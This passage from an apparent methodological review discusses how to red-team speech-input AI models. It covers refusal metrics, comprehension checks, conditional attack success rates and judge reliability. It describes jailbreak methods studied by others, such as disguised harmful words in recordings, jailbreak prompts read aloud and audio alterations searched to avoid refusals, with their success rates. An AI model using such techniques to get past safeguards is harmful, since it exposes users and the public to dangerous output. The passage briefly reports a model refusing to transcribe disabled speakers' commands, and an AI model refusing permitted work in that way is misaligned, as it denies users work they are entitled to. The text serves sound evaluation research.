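Van Doren and Ford recommend reporting both how often a model refuses and how harmful its answers are when it doesn't. The last column of the table gives the second result. Qwen VL Plus and Pixtral 12B are 24 points apart on the ordinary rate but 8 points apart when default refusals are excluded. When GPT-4o did engage, about half the ratings were for some degree of harm, though it looks fairly safe on the ordinary rate.

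The ordinary rate better measures how much harmful material a model produces, because a refusal protects the public just as well as a careful answer does. The rate without refusals compares models on different prompts, since each model refused a different set. It is most useful as a warning that GPT-4o's safety in this test depended on frequent refusals, which a developer might reduce in the next version to make the model more helpful.

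The drop in default refusals in GPT-5, from 62.8% to 0.4%, may partly reflect a change of style. A response that explains why the model won't help and offers something safer isn't a default refusal, though it may withhold the same information. The second panel often used the label for Qwen Omni, so the raters hadn't stopped applying it. Separate labels for "declined" and "answered harmlessly" would have captured the difference better than a label reserved for stock phrases.

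### Adapting the design to speech

Most of this design carries over to spoken requests. A team could have experienced red teamers write requests that sound natural both typed and spoken, then record the exact words. Raters should read transcripts of the answers, since a recognisable product voice would identify the model, and they should not know which model answered or whether the request was typed or spoken. Anything harmful in the sound of the answer would need a separate rating. If the team keeps the recordings fixed and doesn't publish all of them, it can use them to test later models.

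*Alignment Drift* notes that it left out audio and other kinds of input, and that its results may not hold outside U.S. English. A spoken version of the study would need four additions.

Using recordings from several speakers keeps the results from all depending on one accent and one way of talking.

It would also need a comprehension check. The Appen raters judged only how harmful a response was, so an answer that was harmless because the model had misread the picture counted as safe. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) shows how misleading this can be, even with typed prompts. Its human raters scored refusal and comprehension separately. In Yoruba, the open model Qwen3 32B had an attack success rate of only 1% because it understood almost none of the prompts. Poor speech recognition could make a model look safer than it is in the same way, in any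 language.

A study could learn far more about how consistently a model refuses by running each prompt several times and collecting fewer ratings per response. With 363 prompt pairs, four models and five attempts at each prompt, it would collect 14,520 responses. Twelve ratings per response would be expensive, at 174,240 in total, but three would require 43,560, only a quarter more than Appen collected in its second phase.

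Testing in more languages again raises the problem of changing rater panels. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, two native speakers translated the prompts into Mexican Spanish and a third reviewed the translations. Pixtral Large had the highest attack success rate in English and Qwen Omni the highest in Spanish. The paper argues that lenient Spanish-speaking raters can't explain the change in ranking, since uniform leniency would leave the ranking the same. But leniency needn't be uniform, as the three omitted English speakers seem to show. A safer design would use bilingual raters who score both languages. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual test with text and images, already has each response rated by three people who are fluent in English and the target language and have lived in the place concerned.

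## Checking whether the model understood the speech

A harmless answer is good evidence of safety only if the model understood the request. For example, a model might mishear a request for how to steal a car as "seal a car" and explain how to replace a door seal. This answer lowers the attack success rate, but it is harmless only because the model misheard. Savoldi and colleagues looked for such answers among the responses to their RedVox recordings.

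The score can also make the model look less safe than it is. If the model replies "I can't help with that", a tester may count the reply as a failure to understand, because it doesn't mention cars or theft, and drop it. Unsafe answers then make up a larger share of the remaining replies. A search for refusal phrases would also count the advice about door seals as a successful attack.

*Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) shows that a safety score can mean little when a model barely understands speech. The paper tracked speech-input versions of a small text model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, during training. After 2,000 steps, two versions scored 25.3% and 25.7% on spoken four-option multiple-choice questions, about the same as guessing. Yet on spoken AdvBench requests, where higher scores are better, they scored 77.5% and 32.2%. The second version later improved to 36.0% on the questions and 80.0% on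 spoken AdvBench, while its typed AdvBench score stayed at 88.1%. The gap between its typed and spoken safety scores therefore shrank from 56 points to 8, probably largely because the model had learned to understand more of the speech.

### Raw and conditional rates

One remedy is to calculate the conditional unsafe rate, which is the share of understood requests that the model answered unsafely. The example below uses invented numbers to show why this rate can matter. In the example, every unsafe answer followed a request the model understood.

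| | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Requests understood | 990 | 800 |
| Unsafe answers | 50 | 48 |
| Raw unsafe rate | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Conditional unsafe rate | 5.1% | 6.0% |

The raw rates make speech look slightly safer, and the conditional rates reverse the order. In general:

raw rate = (share understood × unsafe rate when understood) + (share misunderstood × unsafe rate when misunderstood)

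For speech, this gives an overall unsafe rate of 0.80 × 6.0% + 0.20 × 0% = 4.8%. The unsafe rate for misheard requests won't always be zero, because a model can mistake one harmful request for another or hear only the most dangerous part of a request.

The raw rate describes the current product, but the conditional rate better predicts what a determined user could get, since a user the model mishears can repeat the request more clearly. It also better predicts how later versions will behave, because a developer may improve speech recognition without changing the safety training.

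### A study that tests comprehension first

Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, used conditional rates to test Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2-Audio. They took 1,400 unsafe requests from CoSafe, an existing typed set, with 100 in each of 14 categories, and gave each model the typed and spoken versions of each request. All the recordings used the same synthetic female voice, with a neutral tone and an American accent.

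A separate language model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, judged comprehension by comparing the original question with the answer. An answer passed if it related to the intent of the question, even if it refused or steered the user elsewhere. It failed if it was irrelevant or nonsensical, or merely repeated the question. The judge also sorted answers into four groups: refusals, harmless answers that didn't refuse, risky answers with warnings, and plainly harmful answers. The study counts risky answers as unsafe despite their warnings. Its two main measures are:

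conditional refusal rate = refusals to understood requests ÷ understood requests

conditional attack success rate = unsafe answers to understood requests ÷ understood requests

| Average over 14 categories, spoken requests | Phi-4-Multimodal | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional refusal rate | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Harmless without refusing | 39.6% | 41.9% |
| Conditional attack success rate | 9.9% | 11.4% |

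Attack success rates varied widely around the averages by topic. Phi-4's rate was 1.1% for controversial topics and 18.6% for animal abuse. Qwen2-Audio's highest rate was 21.3%, for drug abuse.

The paper doesn't report how many requests each model understood, but its percentages are precise enough to estimate the counts. For animal abuse, Phi-4's three rates are 30.93%, 50.51% and 18.56%, which correspond to 30, 49 and 18 answers out of 97. Repeating this for every category, and taking the largest total up to 100 that fits, gives about 1,340 understood requests for Phi-4 (96%) and 1,269 for Qwen2-Audio (91%). Out of all 1,400 requests, the unsafe rates are 9.6% for Phi-4 and 10.4% for Qwen2-Audio. Counting only understood requests therefore widened the gap between the models from about 0.9 points to 1.5, which is still small enough to be chance.

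Refusals are hard to judge with this method. "I can't help with that" relates to the intent of almost any harmful question, so it passes the comprehension check even if the model caught only one alarming word. About half of Phi-4's answers were refusals. Its overall conditional rate is 10% if it understood every request it refused, and 20% if it understood none of them, because only 662 understood requests would remain. The true rate is probably much closer to 10%, but a study could easily report both.

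Aloufi and colleagues also had a co-author label 150 answers without seeing the judge's labels. Agreement was 85% across several tasks combined, with 96% on comprehension but only 68% on the four safety labels, which the co-author checked on 50 answers. If the sample resembled the full set, a judge that marked every request as understood would have done nearly as well on comprehension. The low agreement on safety labels may matter less, because confusing a refusal with another harmless answer doesn't change the attack success rate, but the paper doesn't break the disagreements down by label, so it's hard to tell how many were of this kind.

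The single voice was chosen to keep differences between speakers out of the safety results, but those results therefore describe only clear American speech. In a separate fairness test, Aloufi and colleagues found that the severity of the models' answers to the same request changed with the speaker's accent. For Phi-4, the difference was especially large between African accents and English or American ones.

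The paper reports that safety fell by about 22% for Phi-4 and 31% for Qwen2-Audio when the input changed from text to speech. These are relative changes, not percentage points, and the paper doesn't give the text safety rates used to calculate them. It also describes filtering each answer separately for comprehension, so the text and speech figures may cover different requests.

### Comparing the same requests

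Conditional rates can mislead because they exclude the requests the model misunderstood. A model is more likely to misunderstand long sentences, rare words and slang, and requests with these features may also be more or less likely to get an unsafe answer. In the invented example, the typed rate covers 990 requests and the spoken rate 800, so the two rates could differ even if speech had no effect on safety.

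Judging by the numbers reconstructed from Aloufi and colleagues, such losses can be quite uneven. Qwen2-Audio apparently understood 98 of 100 requests about animal abuse but only 82 of 100 about hate speech. This may be partly because an answer fails if it repeats the question. Repeating a hateful remark is arguably a harmful answer, but the rule excludes it from the count. The paper averages its 14 categories equally, so hate speech keeps its full weight in the overall figure, but this doesn't correct for the answers lost within each category.

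Uneven losses matter because models differ in which harms they handle badly. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a test of multimodal assistants, broke down the unsafe rate for audio input by six types of harm, including physical, financial and sexual harm. The gap between the rate for each type and the model's overall rate varied considerably across models. If one model mishears mostly financial requests and another mostly sexual ones, their conditional rates cover different mixtures of harm.

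The remedy is to compare only requests that the model understood in both forms. Suppose the model also understood the typed versions of all 800 spoken requests that it understood in the example. The comparison then excludes the other 190 typed requests and any unsafe answers to them. If 2 of the 50 unsafe typed answers were to those 190 requests, the typed rate becomes 48 out of 800, or 6.0%, the same as the spoken rate. If 20 were, the typed rate becomes 30 out of 800, or 3.8%, and the difference between typing and speech is larger than it first appeared. Both cases produce the same totals in the table, so a study has to keep the result for each request.

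A comparison on the shared set is fair, but it covers only the easier 800 requests. The study should give the size of that set and the raw rates with the result. The tester could also record the misheard requests again in a clearer voice and report those results separately. If the model understands most of them the second time, the tester learns something about requests that the study would otherwise discard.

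### Separating mishearing from the effect of audio

In a three-arm control, the model receives each request as the original text, as a speech recogniser's transcript of the recording, and as the recording itself. This alternative doesn't require a judge to decide what the model understood.

| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| Original text and transcript | Some words are wrong or missing, but both versions are typed |
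| Transcript and recording | The model hears the request instead of reading it |
| Original text and recording | Both of the above |

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 50 of 1,000 requests presented as the original text, 42 presented as transcripts of the recordings, and 48 presented as the recordings themselves. The unsafe rate is 0.2 percentage points lower for recordings than for the original text, which is the sum of two opposite effects. Recognition errors lower the rate by 0.8 points, and receiving the request as audio instead of text raises it by 0.6. A study that compared only the typed and spoken versions would report almost no effect.

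Testers should send the text versions to the speech-input model itself, not to the text model it was built from, because audio training can weaken refusals even for typed requests. Any accompanying instruction should be the same for the spoken and text versions. Feng and colleagues compared their spoken requests with the original text, but sent each recording with a typed instruction to respond to it.

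Billa gives a useful account of when a transcript can stand in for a recording. Let A be the audio, T its transcript and Y the right label for a task. The "acoustic surplus" is then:

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If the surplus is close to zero, the transcript contains nearly everything in the recording that bears on the label. In a red-team study, the label could be whether the model should refuse. The words are enough to decide this for an ordinary request for help with fraud, but may not be for a question about alcohol in what sounds like a child's voice.

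Even when the words are enough, an outside recogniser is only a proxy for a model that takes in audio directly, because the two may get different words wrong. The proxy seems good for some models. Ultravox and a pipeline with the same language model both mistook "mountie" for "Amante", lost the clue that the question was about Canada, and chose the same wrong city. When both misclassified a news story, the transcript was correct 81% of the time, so most of those errors came from the language model. The proxy is worse for Qwen2-Audio, whose agreement with its matching pipeline on whether a text was positive or negative was only 0.54, compared with 0.75 for Ultravox.

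A separate recogniser's transcript is a worse proxy for what the model heard when the recording is noisy. In Billa's babble test, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 10.2 points of accuracy, while the strong pipeline, which used Whisper as its recogniser, lost 2.6 on the same task. In a safety test on noisy recordings, a Whisper transcript would include words that Gemini missed. The comparison between transcript and recording would then reflect Gemini's extra mishearing as well as any effect of audio on its refusals, so Gemini could look safer with audio than it is. Running a second, weaker recogniser would give some idea of how much the result depends on transcript quality, but it wouldn't show what Gemini heard.

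Published studies contain most of the parts of a three-arm control. Feng and colleagues had original text and recordings, but no transcripts. Billa had transcripts and recordings, but tested ordinary classification and questions, not harmful requests. *Understanding the Modality Gap* comes closer, because it tested AdvBench requests in typed and spoken form and built pipelines in which Whisper transcribes speech for a language model. Such a pipeline can serve as the transcript arm only if its language model is the same one that receives the typed and spoken versions. The full control is best treated as a proposal that follows from these designs, not as an established red-teaming method.

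### How the checks themselves fail

A study can check comprehension by transcribing the recording with a separate speech recogniser, but the recogniser may do worse on some kinds of harm. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) measured this using speech whose exact words they knew. They took 100 harmless synthetic dialogues in English and had GPT-4o rewrite one turn at a time, adding content from one of eight harm categories at one of five levels of severity. A synthetic voice modelled on the original speaker read the new turn. This produced 24,000 dialogues, each with one harmful turn.

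The large version of Whisper had a word error rate of 1.45% on harmless turns and 1.95% on harmful ones. The rate was 2.83% for self-harm and between 1.51% and 1.80% for six of the other categories. Only "overall", a catch-all for concerning content of any type, had a higher rate than self-harm, at 3.05%. The smaller Whisper made more errors but showed the same pattern, with a rate of 7.25% for self-harm. Error rates did not vary consistently with severity.

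Even rates this low can affect many requests, because the chance of an error grows with the length of the request. If errors were independent, 29% of 12-word requests about self-harm would contain at least one error, compared with 17% of those about violence. In practice errors cluster, so both figures are probably too high. A model that is equally vulnerable on both topics could look safer on self-harm because it misheard more of those requests. Dropping the misheard requests would leave self-harm underrepresented.

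Ivry and Watanabe think the language of self-harm is inherently harder to recognise, so they expect the difference to persist in real speech. Their evidence is that re-recording the harmless turns in a synthetic voice barely changed Whisper's error rate. But that test didn't cover the harmful turns, which came with new emotions such as anxiety and which the voice may have read less clearly. The study by Aloufi and colleagues also shows no such pattern, as its reconstructed comprehension rates for self-harm were 94% and 90%, close to each model's average.

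Testers can ask the model itself to transcribe the speech instead of using a separate recogniser, but the model may refuse. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on transcribing 11,218 recordings of people with dysarthria, a motor disorder that affects speech. Given a plain instruction, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused 2.4% of the time. When the researchers added clinical information about the speaker, it refused about 24% of the time overall and 52% of the time for short commands like those people give a digital assistant. Instead of transcribing these commands, the model took them as addressed to itself and declined to carry them out.

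When a model refuses to transcribe a recording, its reply shares almost no words with the speech, so the word error rate is about as high as if the model had misheard nearly everything. Yet the model must have recognised something in the recording as a command. Such refusals could well be more common with harmful requests, and the check would then discard the requests that the model had recognised as harmful.

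The wording of the instruction can distort this check even when the model doesn't refuse. Audio Flamingo 3 had a word error rate of 49.5% under the most basic prompt, largely because it described or commented on the recordings instead of transcribing them. A more structured prompt cut the rate to about 16% on the same recordings, so the first figure badly understated what the model could recognise. Moure and colleagues also found that Whisper large-v3 got 14.4% of the words wrong on this speech, several times its error rate on Ivry and Watanabe's synthetic voices, so a comprehension rate measured with one clear voice won't hold for every speaker.

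Counting refusals as errors has distorted a published ability score. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether two clips came from the same speaker as part of *SEA-SPEECHBENCH*, a set of speech tests covering 11 languages used in Southeast Asia. With English prompts, GPT-4o scored 14.49%, the lowest of all the models. It refused 89.5% of the questions and answered the rest correctly. Liao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was following a policy against identifying speakers. That is plausible, but GPT-4o may have answered only the easy questions, so its perfect record on those doesn't prove that it could have answered the others. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored nearly as badly and also refused often, but many of its answers were wrong. The researchers could see this difference only after separating refusals from mistakes.

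A safety study should not treat a refusal as proof that the model understood the request, or as a failure to understand it. The tester could check comprehension separately, for example by asking a harmless question that uses the same difficult words in the same voice. A correct answer would show that the model can recognise the words, but not that it recognised them in the request it refused.

### Judges that read and judges that hear

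Speech recognition can also affect the judge. If a product answers aloud, testers have to either transcribe the answer, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or use a judge that accepts audio. The comprehension judge should see the original text of the request. If it instead sees a transcript with the error "seal a car", it will conclude that a model explaining door seals understood the request.

Ivry and Watanabe's main experiment compared judges that read dialogues with judges that heard them. Each judge gave a dialogue a safety score from 0 to 1. For each level of severity, the researchers calculated how far the judge's average score fell from the original harmless dialogues to the altered ones, and they took the smallest fall as the judge's sensitivity. A value near zero means that the harmful turn barely lowered the average score at one or more levels. A negative value means that, on average, the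 judge scored the harmful versions as safer than the originals at one or more levels. The judges rated whole dialogues rather than a model's answers to harmful requests, so the experiment supports only an indirect comparison with red-team judging.

The most sensitive judge was a text-only model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its sensitivity was 0.457 when it read the exact words but 0.282 when it read transcripts from the large Whisper, although fewer than 2% of the words in the harmful turns were wrong. Ivry and Watanabe's explanation is that only a few words in a dialogue reveal the harm, so a small error can remove the evidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Whisper made almost three times as many errors, yet Llama's sensitivity with its transcripts was 0.288. Something else about the transcripts, such as punctuation or altered boundaries between turns, may also have affected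 the judge.

Judges that accept audio avoid this problem in principle. In practice, hearing the dialogue often didn't help. The paper gives these sensitivities for six audio models, using exact transcripts:

| Judge | Transcript only | Audio only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | −0.015 | 0.011 | −0.114 |
| MERaLiON-2 | 0.204 | 0.169 | 0.198 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.037 | −0.064 | 0.048 |
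| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.028 | 0.089 | 0.090 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −0.126 | −0.158 | −0.109 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.066 |

Only Qwen2.5-Omni gained much from audio, and its margins of error overlap heavily. The figures also differ from others in the same paper. In what the paper calls the full corpus-wide evaluation, Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity was 0.229 with transcripts and 0.231 with transcripts and audio, and MERaLiON did best with audio alone. The table may use a smaller sample, but the paper doesn't explain the difference, so the ranking of these judges isn't very reliable.

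Audio can still be useful as a backup when the transcript is poor. With exact transcripts, Gemini ordered every pair of severity levels correctly. With transcripts from the large Whisper model, it ordered only 40% of the pairs correctly, but adding the recording raised this to 80%. Audio can also make a judge less consistent. In the full evaluation, adding it barely changed Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity, but the average effect of moving the harmful turn from the start of the dialogue to the end grew from 0.029 to 0.294.

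When the researchers scrambled the words but kept the rhythm and loudness of the speech, some judges still reacted to the voice, though not all in the same direction. An audio judge is therefore most useful for harm in the sound, such as a threatening tone, which a transcript leaves out. For harm in the words, a transcript judge seems at least as good if the tester knows how much transcription errors affect it. The tester can measure this by having a synthetic voice read written answers aloud, transcribing the recordings, and comparing the judge's ratings of the original answers and the transcripts.

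## Experiments that compare typed and synthetic spoken requests

Synthetic speech makes it easy to build matched pairs of typed and spoken requests. In 2024, Yang and colleagues used it to record 350 harmful questions in seven categories from FigStep, a set originally built to attack models that accept images. Two much larger collections followed in 2025. Speech appears to weaken a model's safeguards by different amounts in the three projects, largely because they made different comparisons.

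### The 2024 experiment

Yang and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and four open models (Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and two sizes of SALMONN). Each model received every question in three forms: typed alone, typed with an instruction to answer in detail, and as a recording with nearly the same typed instruction. Google's text-to-speech system produced the recordings. The researchers sent each question five times and ran the whole experiment three times, which gives 5,250 answers per model for each form. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies unsafe content, judged the answers.

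| Model | Typed question alone | Typed, with instruction | Spoken, with instruction | Spoken, at least one harmful answer in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 7.5% | 19.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.6% | 10.9% | 28.1% | 56.7% |
| SALMONN 7B | 24.0% | 50.5% | 52.1% | 67.3% |
| SALMONN 13B | 38.9% | 62.6% | 68.8% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The first three columns of figures show the share of all answers that were harmful. The last column shows the share of questions that received a harmful answer in at least one of five attempts.

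The closest comparison is between the typed and spoken versions that both include an instruction. Moving the question from text to speech raised the share of harmful answers by 37 percentage points for Qwen-Audio and 17 for Qwen2-Audio, but by less than 2 for SALMONN 7B. Compared with the typed question alone, SALMONN 7B's rate appears to double when the question is spoken, but nearly all of that increase comes from the instruction.

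Even the closer comparison changes both the form of the question and whether a recording is attached. When Yang and colleagues attached random noise or silence to typed questions, the noise affected all four open models, and the silence affected the two Qwen models. Some of the increase for the Qwen models may therefore come from attaching any audio, whatever it contains. A typed question with a silent recording attached would be a useful baseline.

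The paper's headline figure, an average attack success rate of 69.14% for the open models on spoken questions, is the average of the last column. The average share of individual answers that were harmful is 51.4%. Both are correct, but only the second can be compared with a study that sends each request once.

Another headline figure, an average "safety drop" of 45.15% for the two Qwen models, is also easy to misread because it compares the audio models' answers to spoken questions with the answers to typed questions from the text model they were built from. A question again counts as a failure if any of five answers is harmful. About 14 of the 45 points appear when the audio models receive typed questions, so they reflect the audio training. The other 31 appear when the same models receive speech.

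The SALMONN results are harder to interpret because these models often gave irrelevant answers. Yang and colleagues looked at the first words of each answer and found that Qwen2-Audio's safe answers mostly began with an explicit refusal, while its harmful ones tended to start with the steps or repeat the question. SALMONN 7B's safe and harmful answers mostly began the same way, which suggests that it tried to answer nearly everything and was often safe by accident. Its text backbone had little safety training, so the model is a poor test of whether such training carries over to speech.

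Gemini 1.5 Pro performed almost perfectly on plain questions from FigStep, but Yang and colleagues jailbroke it with a 70.67% success rate by disguising the harmful words in the recording. Their requests came from AdvBench, so the gap between the two rates isn't an exact measure of the disguise's effect, but it is too large to be explained by any plausible difference between the question sets.

Work since the 2024 results suggests that safety training is much less effective against spoken requests in some models but only slightly less effective in others. The 2024 results had suggested that speech was a general weakness of open models. However, the open models in *VoxSafeBench* refused the great majority of undisguised requests, and the two large benchmarks that began in 2025 don't show a consistent drop in safety for spoken requests either.

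### Written jailbreaks read aloud

*Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AJailBench, a collection of 1,495 jailbreak prompts in ten categories. Some came from research papers and online forums, and automatic tools generated the rest. Google's text-to-speech service converted them to speech in 118 synthetic voices with British, Australian, American or Indian accents. A conference version published in July 2026 has the same number of prompts, but the detailed results here come from the May 2025 version.

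The researchers kept only prompts that had already jailbroken ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. This made the test harder, but the rates therefore don't apply to jailbreaks in general, let alone to ordinary harmful requests. Including the failed prompts would almost certainly have lowered the rates.

The filter also affects the comparison between text and speech, because it selected prompts that worked when typed and excluded any that would work only when spoken. Jailbreaks that work on one model often work on others, so the filter probably favours the typed versions on the later models too. A fairer comparison would include prompts that succeeded in either form, or not filter by success.

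The filter raises the rates more if the older models responded consistently to repeated attempts at the same prompt. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a 20% chance of working on any attempt. One attempt at each would leave about 200 prompts in the collection, but only about 40 of those would work on the next attempt with the same model. If 200 prompts always worked and 800 never did, all 200 would work again. Song and colleagues don't say how many attempts they made at each prompt, so some of the prompts they kept may have succeeded only by luck.

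The scores included an attack success rate, which is the share of answers that contain no phrase from a list of refusals. GPT-4o also judged whether each answer violated a usage policy.

| Model | No refusal phrase, typed | No refusal phrase, spoken | Policy violation, typed | Policy violation, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | – | 94.5% | – | 84.9% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 67.7% | 85.2% | 65.8% | 74.7% |
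| DiVA | – | 75.2% | – | 58.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 64.8% | 55.2% | 71.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.2% | 54.8% | 80.1% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 19.0% | 49.6% | 35.0% |
| SALMONN | – | 13.7% | – | 57.7% |

On Song and colleagues' main measure, speech lowered the rate by 10 to 13 points for three models and raised it by 17.5 points for LLaMA-Omni, so their conclusion that the models behave very consistently with text and audio seems too strong. The typed results also come from the text-only base models, so for LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio the comparison combines the effect of speech with that of the audio training.

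The experiment did not separately check whether the models understood the prompts, an omission that matters more here than in a test of short questions. Written jailbreaks can be long, and their layout and punctuation are lost when they are read aloud. Some of the automatically generated prompts contained garbled words, which the synthetic voice spelled out letter by letter. Such prompts may be much harder to follow in speech than in text. Lower jailbreak success rates for speech could therefore mean either that the models were safer or that they did not understand the prompts.

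The two measures differ most for SALMONN. Only 13.7% of its answers lacked a refusal phrase, which led Song and colleagues to describe its safety constraints as extremely strict. Yet GPT-4o classified 57.7% of SALMONN's answers as policy violations. At least 44% of the answers must therefore have contained a refusal phrase and still counted as violations. A model can apologise and then comply, but it seems unlikely that SALMONN did so that often.

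Feng and colleagues found the opposite pattern for SALMONN 7B, which seldom used a refusal phrase but gave far fewer harmful answers than that would suggest. The difference may arise because Song and colleagues used different prompts, a different instruction format and possibly a different list of phrases. Matching a phrase such as "Sorry, I can't" could also count an apology for not understanding the audio as a refusal. A refusal-phrase rate from one study therefore does not reliably predict what another will find with the same family of models.

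The GPT-4o judge has problems too. It also rated how harmful each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5. For prompts about harassment and discrimination, the average was between 3.8 and 4.7 for all seven models, even though the share of spoken answers without a refusal phrase ranged from 4.5% to 92.8%. For prompts about decision-making, the average was always between 1.8 and 2.3. The ratings seem to depend largely on the topic of the prompt and much less on how the model answered. If so, the policy scores may have the same weakness.

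Results for individual categories need even more caution. The attack success rates for economic harm are nearly all multiples of one fourteenth, so the category probably contained only 14 prompts. One changed answer would move its rate by about 7 percentage points. *Safety for Whom?* also reports differences between types of harm in audio input, but these mean little unless each type has enough requests.

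### Altered audio and missing refusals

In a second test, on five models, Song and colleagues altered the recordings. The seven available kinds of alteration changed the timing, pitch or loudness of the speech or added other sounds. For each recording, an automatic search looked for the combination of alterations that made the model's answer least similar to a typical refusal.

| Model | No refusal phrase, original | No refusal phrase, altered | Policy violation, original | Policy violation, altered |
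|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 35.6% | 43.3% | 57.7% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1% | 52.6% | 66.4% | 53.7% |
| DiVA | 58.0% | 67.4% | 58.0% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1% | 73.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 31.4% | 35.0% | 24.9% |

With small changes to the audio, the share of answers without a refusal phrase rose for every model, but the share that violated the policy fell for every model. Answers to the altered recordings were also less relevant to the prompt for all five models. Average harm ratings rose slightly for four models, most clearly for Gemini. The evidence is therefore mixed for the paper's claim that these changes make models much less safe. If the changes make a request harder to recognize, a model could easily refuse less often and also give fewer answers that violate the policy.

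This outcome is unsurprising because the search was designed to avoid refusals, not to obtain harmful answers, so an irrelevant answer met its goal as well as a dangerous one did.

The search also tried at least ten versions of each recording before choosing one. Because these models' answers are partly random, even the unaltered recording might have produced a non-refusal in ten attempts. A fair control would send the original recording as many times as the search sent altered ones, then send each chosen recording again and score the new answer.

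Song and colleagues tried to keep the alterations from destroying the meaning. Three undergraduates rated how intelligible 150 altered recordings were, and the researchers used the ratings to limit how far a transcript of the altered speech could differ from a transcript of the original. They set the limit at the point where listeners found most of the recordings difficult to understand, but then used somewhat milder alterations than it allowed and checked every recording by hand. A person could therefore probably understand the speech, but the model may not have been able to.

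The baseline is also uncertain. The attack success rates for the original recordings differ from those in the main results, although the policy scores are identical. For example, SALMONN's rate is 35.6% in this comparison but 13.7% in the main results. If the main results were used as the baseline, the alterations would have lowered the attack success rate for Qwen2-Audio and DiVA. The paper doesn't explain why the rates differ.

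Other researchers use a model's internal parameters to calculate a sound that defeats that particular model. The success rates of those attacks don't apply to commercial services, because outsiders can't access those services' parameters.

### A larger comparison of models and attacks

JALMBench is much larger. The final version, published by Peng and colleagues in 2026, has 11,316 written samples and 245,355 recordings, with more than 1,000 hours of audio. It has nearly five times as many recordings as an earlier version, so older descriptions refer to a considerably smaller test.

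JALMBench covers 12 models and eight attack methods, four originally developed for text models and four designed for audio models. It also includes plain harmful requests, which AJailBench lacks.

In JALMBench, plain spoken requests drew harmful answers 16.3% of the time on average, far below the 51.4% that Yang and colleagues found for their four open models. This difference shows that the open models of 2024 are a bad basis for a general claim about speech. The earlier figure could still be correct, because the two studies used different questions, judges and models, and the instruction in the 2024 study asked for a detailed answer.

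Peng and colleagues conclude that safety training on text can partly transfer to audio, and that it transfers better in models trained on interleaved audio and text. Interleaved training puts both forms in the same sequence, which might teach a model to treat a spoken sentence and its written version as equivalent. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark can't isolate the effect of interleaving because the models it compares also differ in their backbone, data and amount of safety training. A controlled test would require training two copies of one model on the same data, with the audio and text interleaved for only one of them.

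The benchmark also tests five defences, some applied to the prompt and some to the response. Peng and colleagues found that existing general-purpose moderation improved security only slightly, and they call for defences built for audio models. Any such defence also needs testing on harmless requests, to measure how much it hinders ordinary users.

### What synthetic speech makes possible

With synthetic speech, a tester can change one feature of a recording and keep the rest nearly constant, whereas an actor asked to sound angry would probably also change the speed, the pauses and perhaps a word or two. Feng and colleagues relied on this control in their emotion study.

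Using many voices doesn't by itself isolate the effect of the voice. AJailBench has 118 voices but only one recording of each prompt, or about 13 prompts per voice on average. This keeps the overall result from depending on a single speaker. But if one voice had a higher attack success rate than another, the cause could be the voice or the prompts assigned to it. Measuring the effect of the voice would require recording the same prompts in every voice.

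Synthetic speech is also cheap enough to produce on a large scale. Hiring people to record JALMBench's 1,000 hours of audio would be a huge project, and the speakers would have to read thousands of disturbing requests aloud.

Synthetic requests allow this control, but they sound unusually tidy. They normally lack room echo as well as the background noise and overlapping talk that OpenAI mentioned, and the speaker never hesitates, corrects a sentence halfway through or talks around the subject. A tester can add some of this, but adding a recording of rain to a clean voice doesn't reproduce how people raise their voices to be heard over rain.

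A synthetic voice with an Indian accent is one company's version of an accent that varies greatly between regions and speakers. It also reads standard sentences fluently, while a real speaker may choose different words or mix in another language. Testing four such accents is a reasonable start, but it provides little evidence of how a model treats most people who speak English with an accent.

These omissions could bias the results in either direction. Messy speech is harder to understand, so it could make a model look safer by accident. It could also weaken refusals directly, as OpenAI's informal observations of GPT-4o with poor recordings suggested. Synthetic speech is therefore better for measuring the difference between two carefully matched conditions than for estimating how often a product fails with real callers. Estimating that failure rate requires human recordings, such as those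 in RedVox.

### When the harm is in the sound

All these comparisons rest on the assumption that a typed request and its spoken version should get the same answer. That assumption holds when the wording makes the request harmful, but not when the words are harmless and the danger comes from the speaker's voice or background sound.

A study that measures the gap between typed and spoken answers can miss failures when the speaker's voice should change the answer. Suppose someone with badly slurred speech asks, "What's the fastest way to drive home?" Directions are a suitable answer to the typed question, but the spoken one may need a suggestion to get a taxi. A model that ignores the voice will give directions both times, so the study will find no gap. A filter that reads only the transcript would also miss the slurred speech.

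A better model might answer the typed and spoken versions of a request differently, and a study comparing the two would count the difference as inconsistency. Typed input can still serve as a control for whether the model understands the words, but it can't set the standard for a safe answer.

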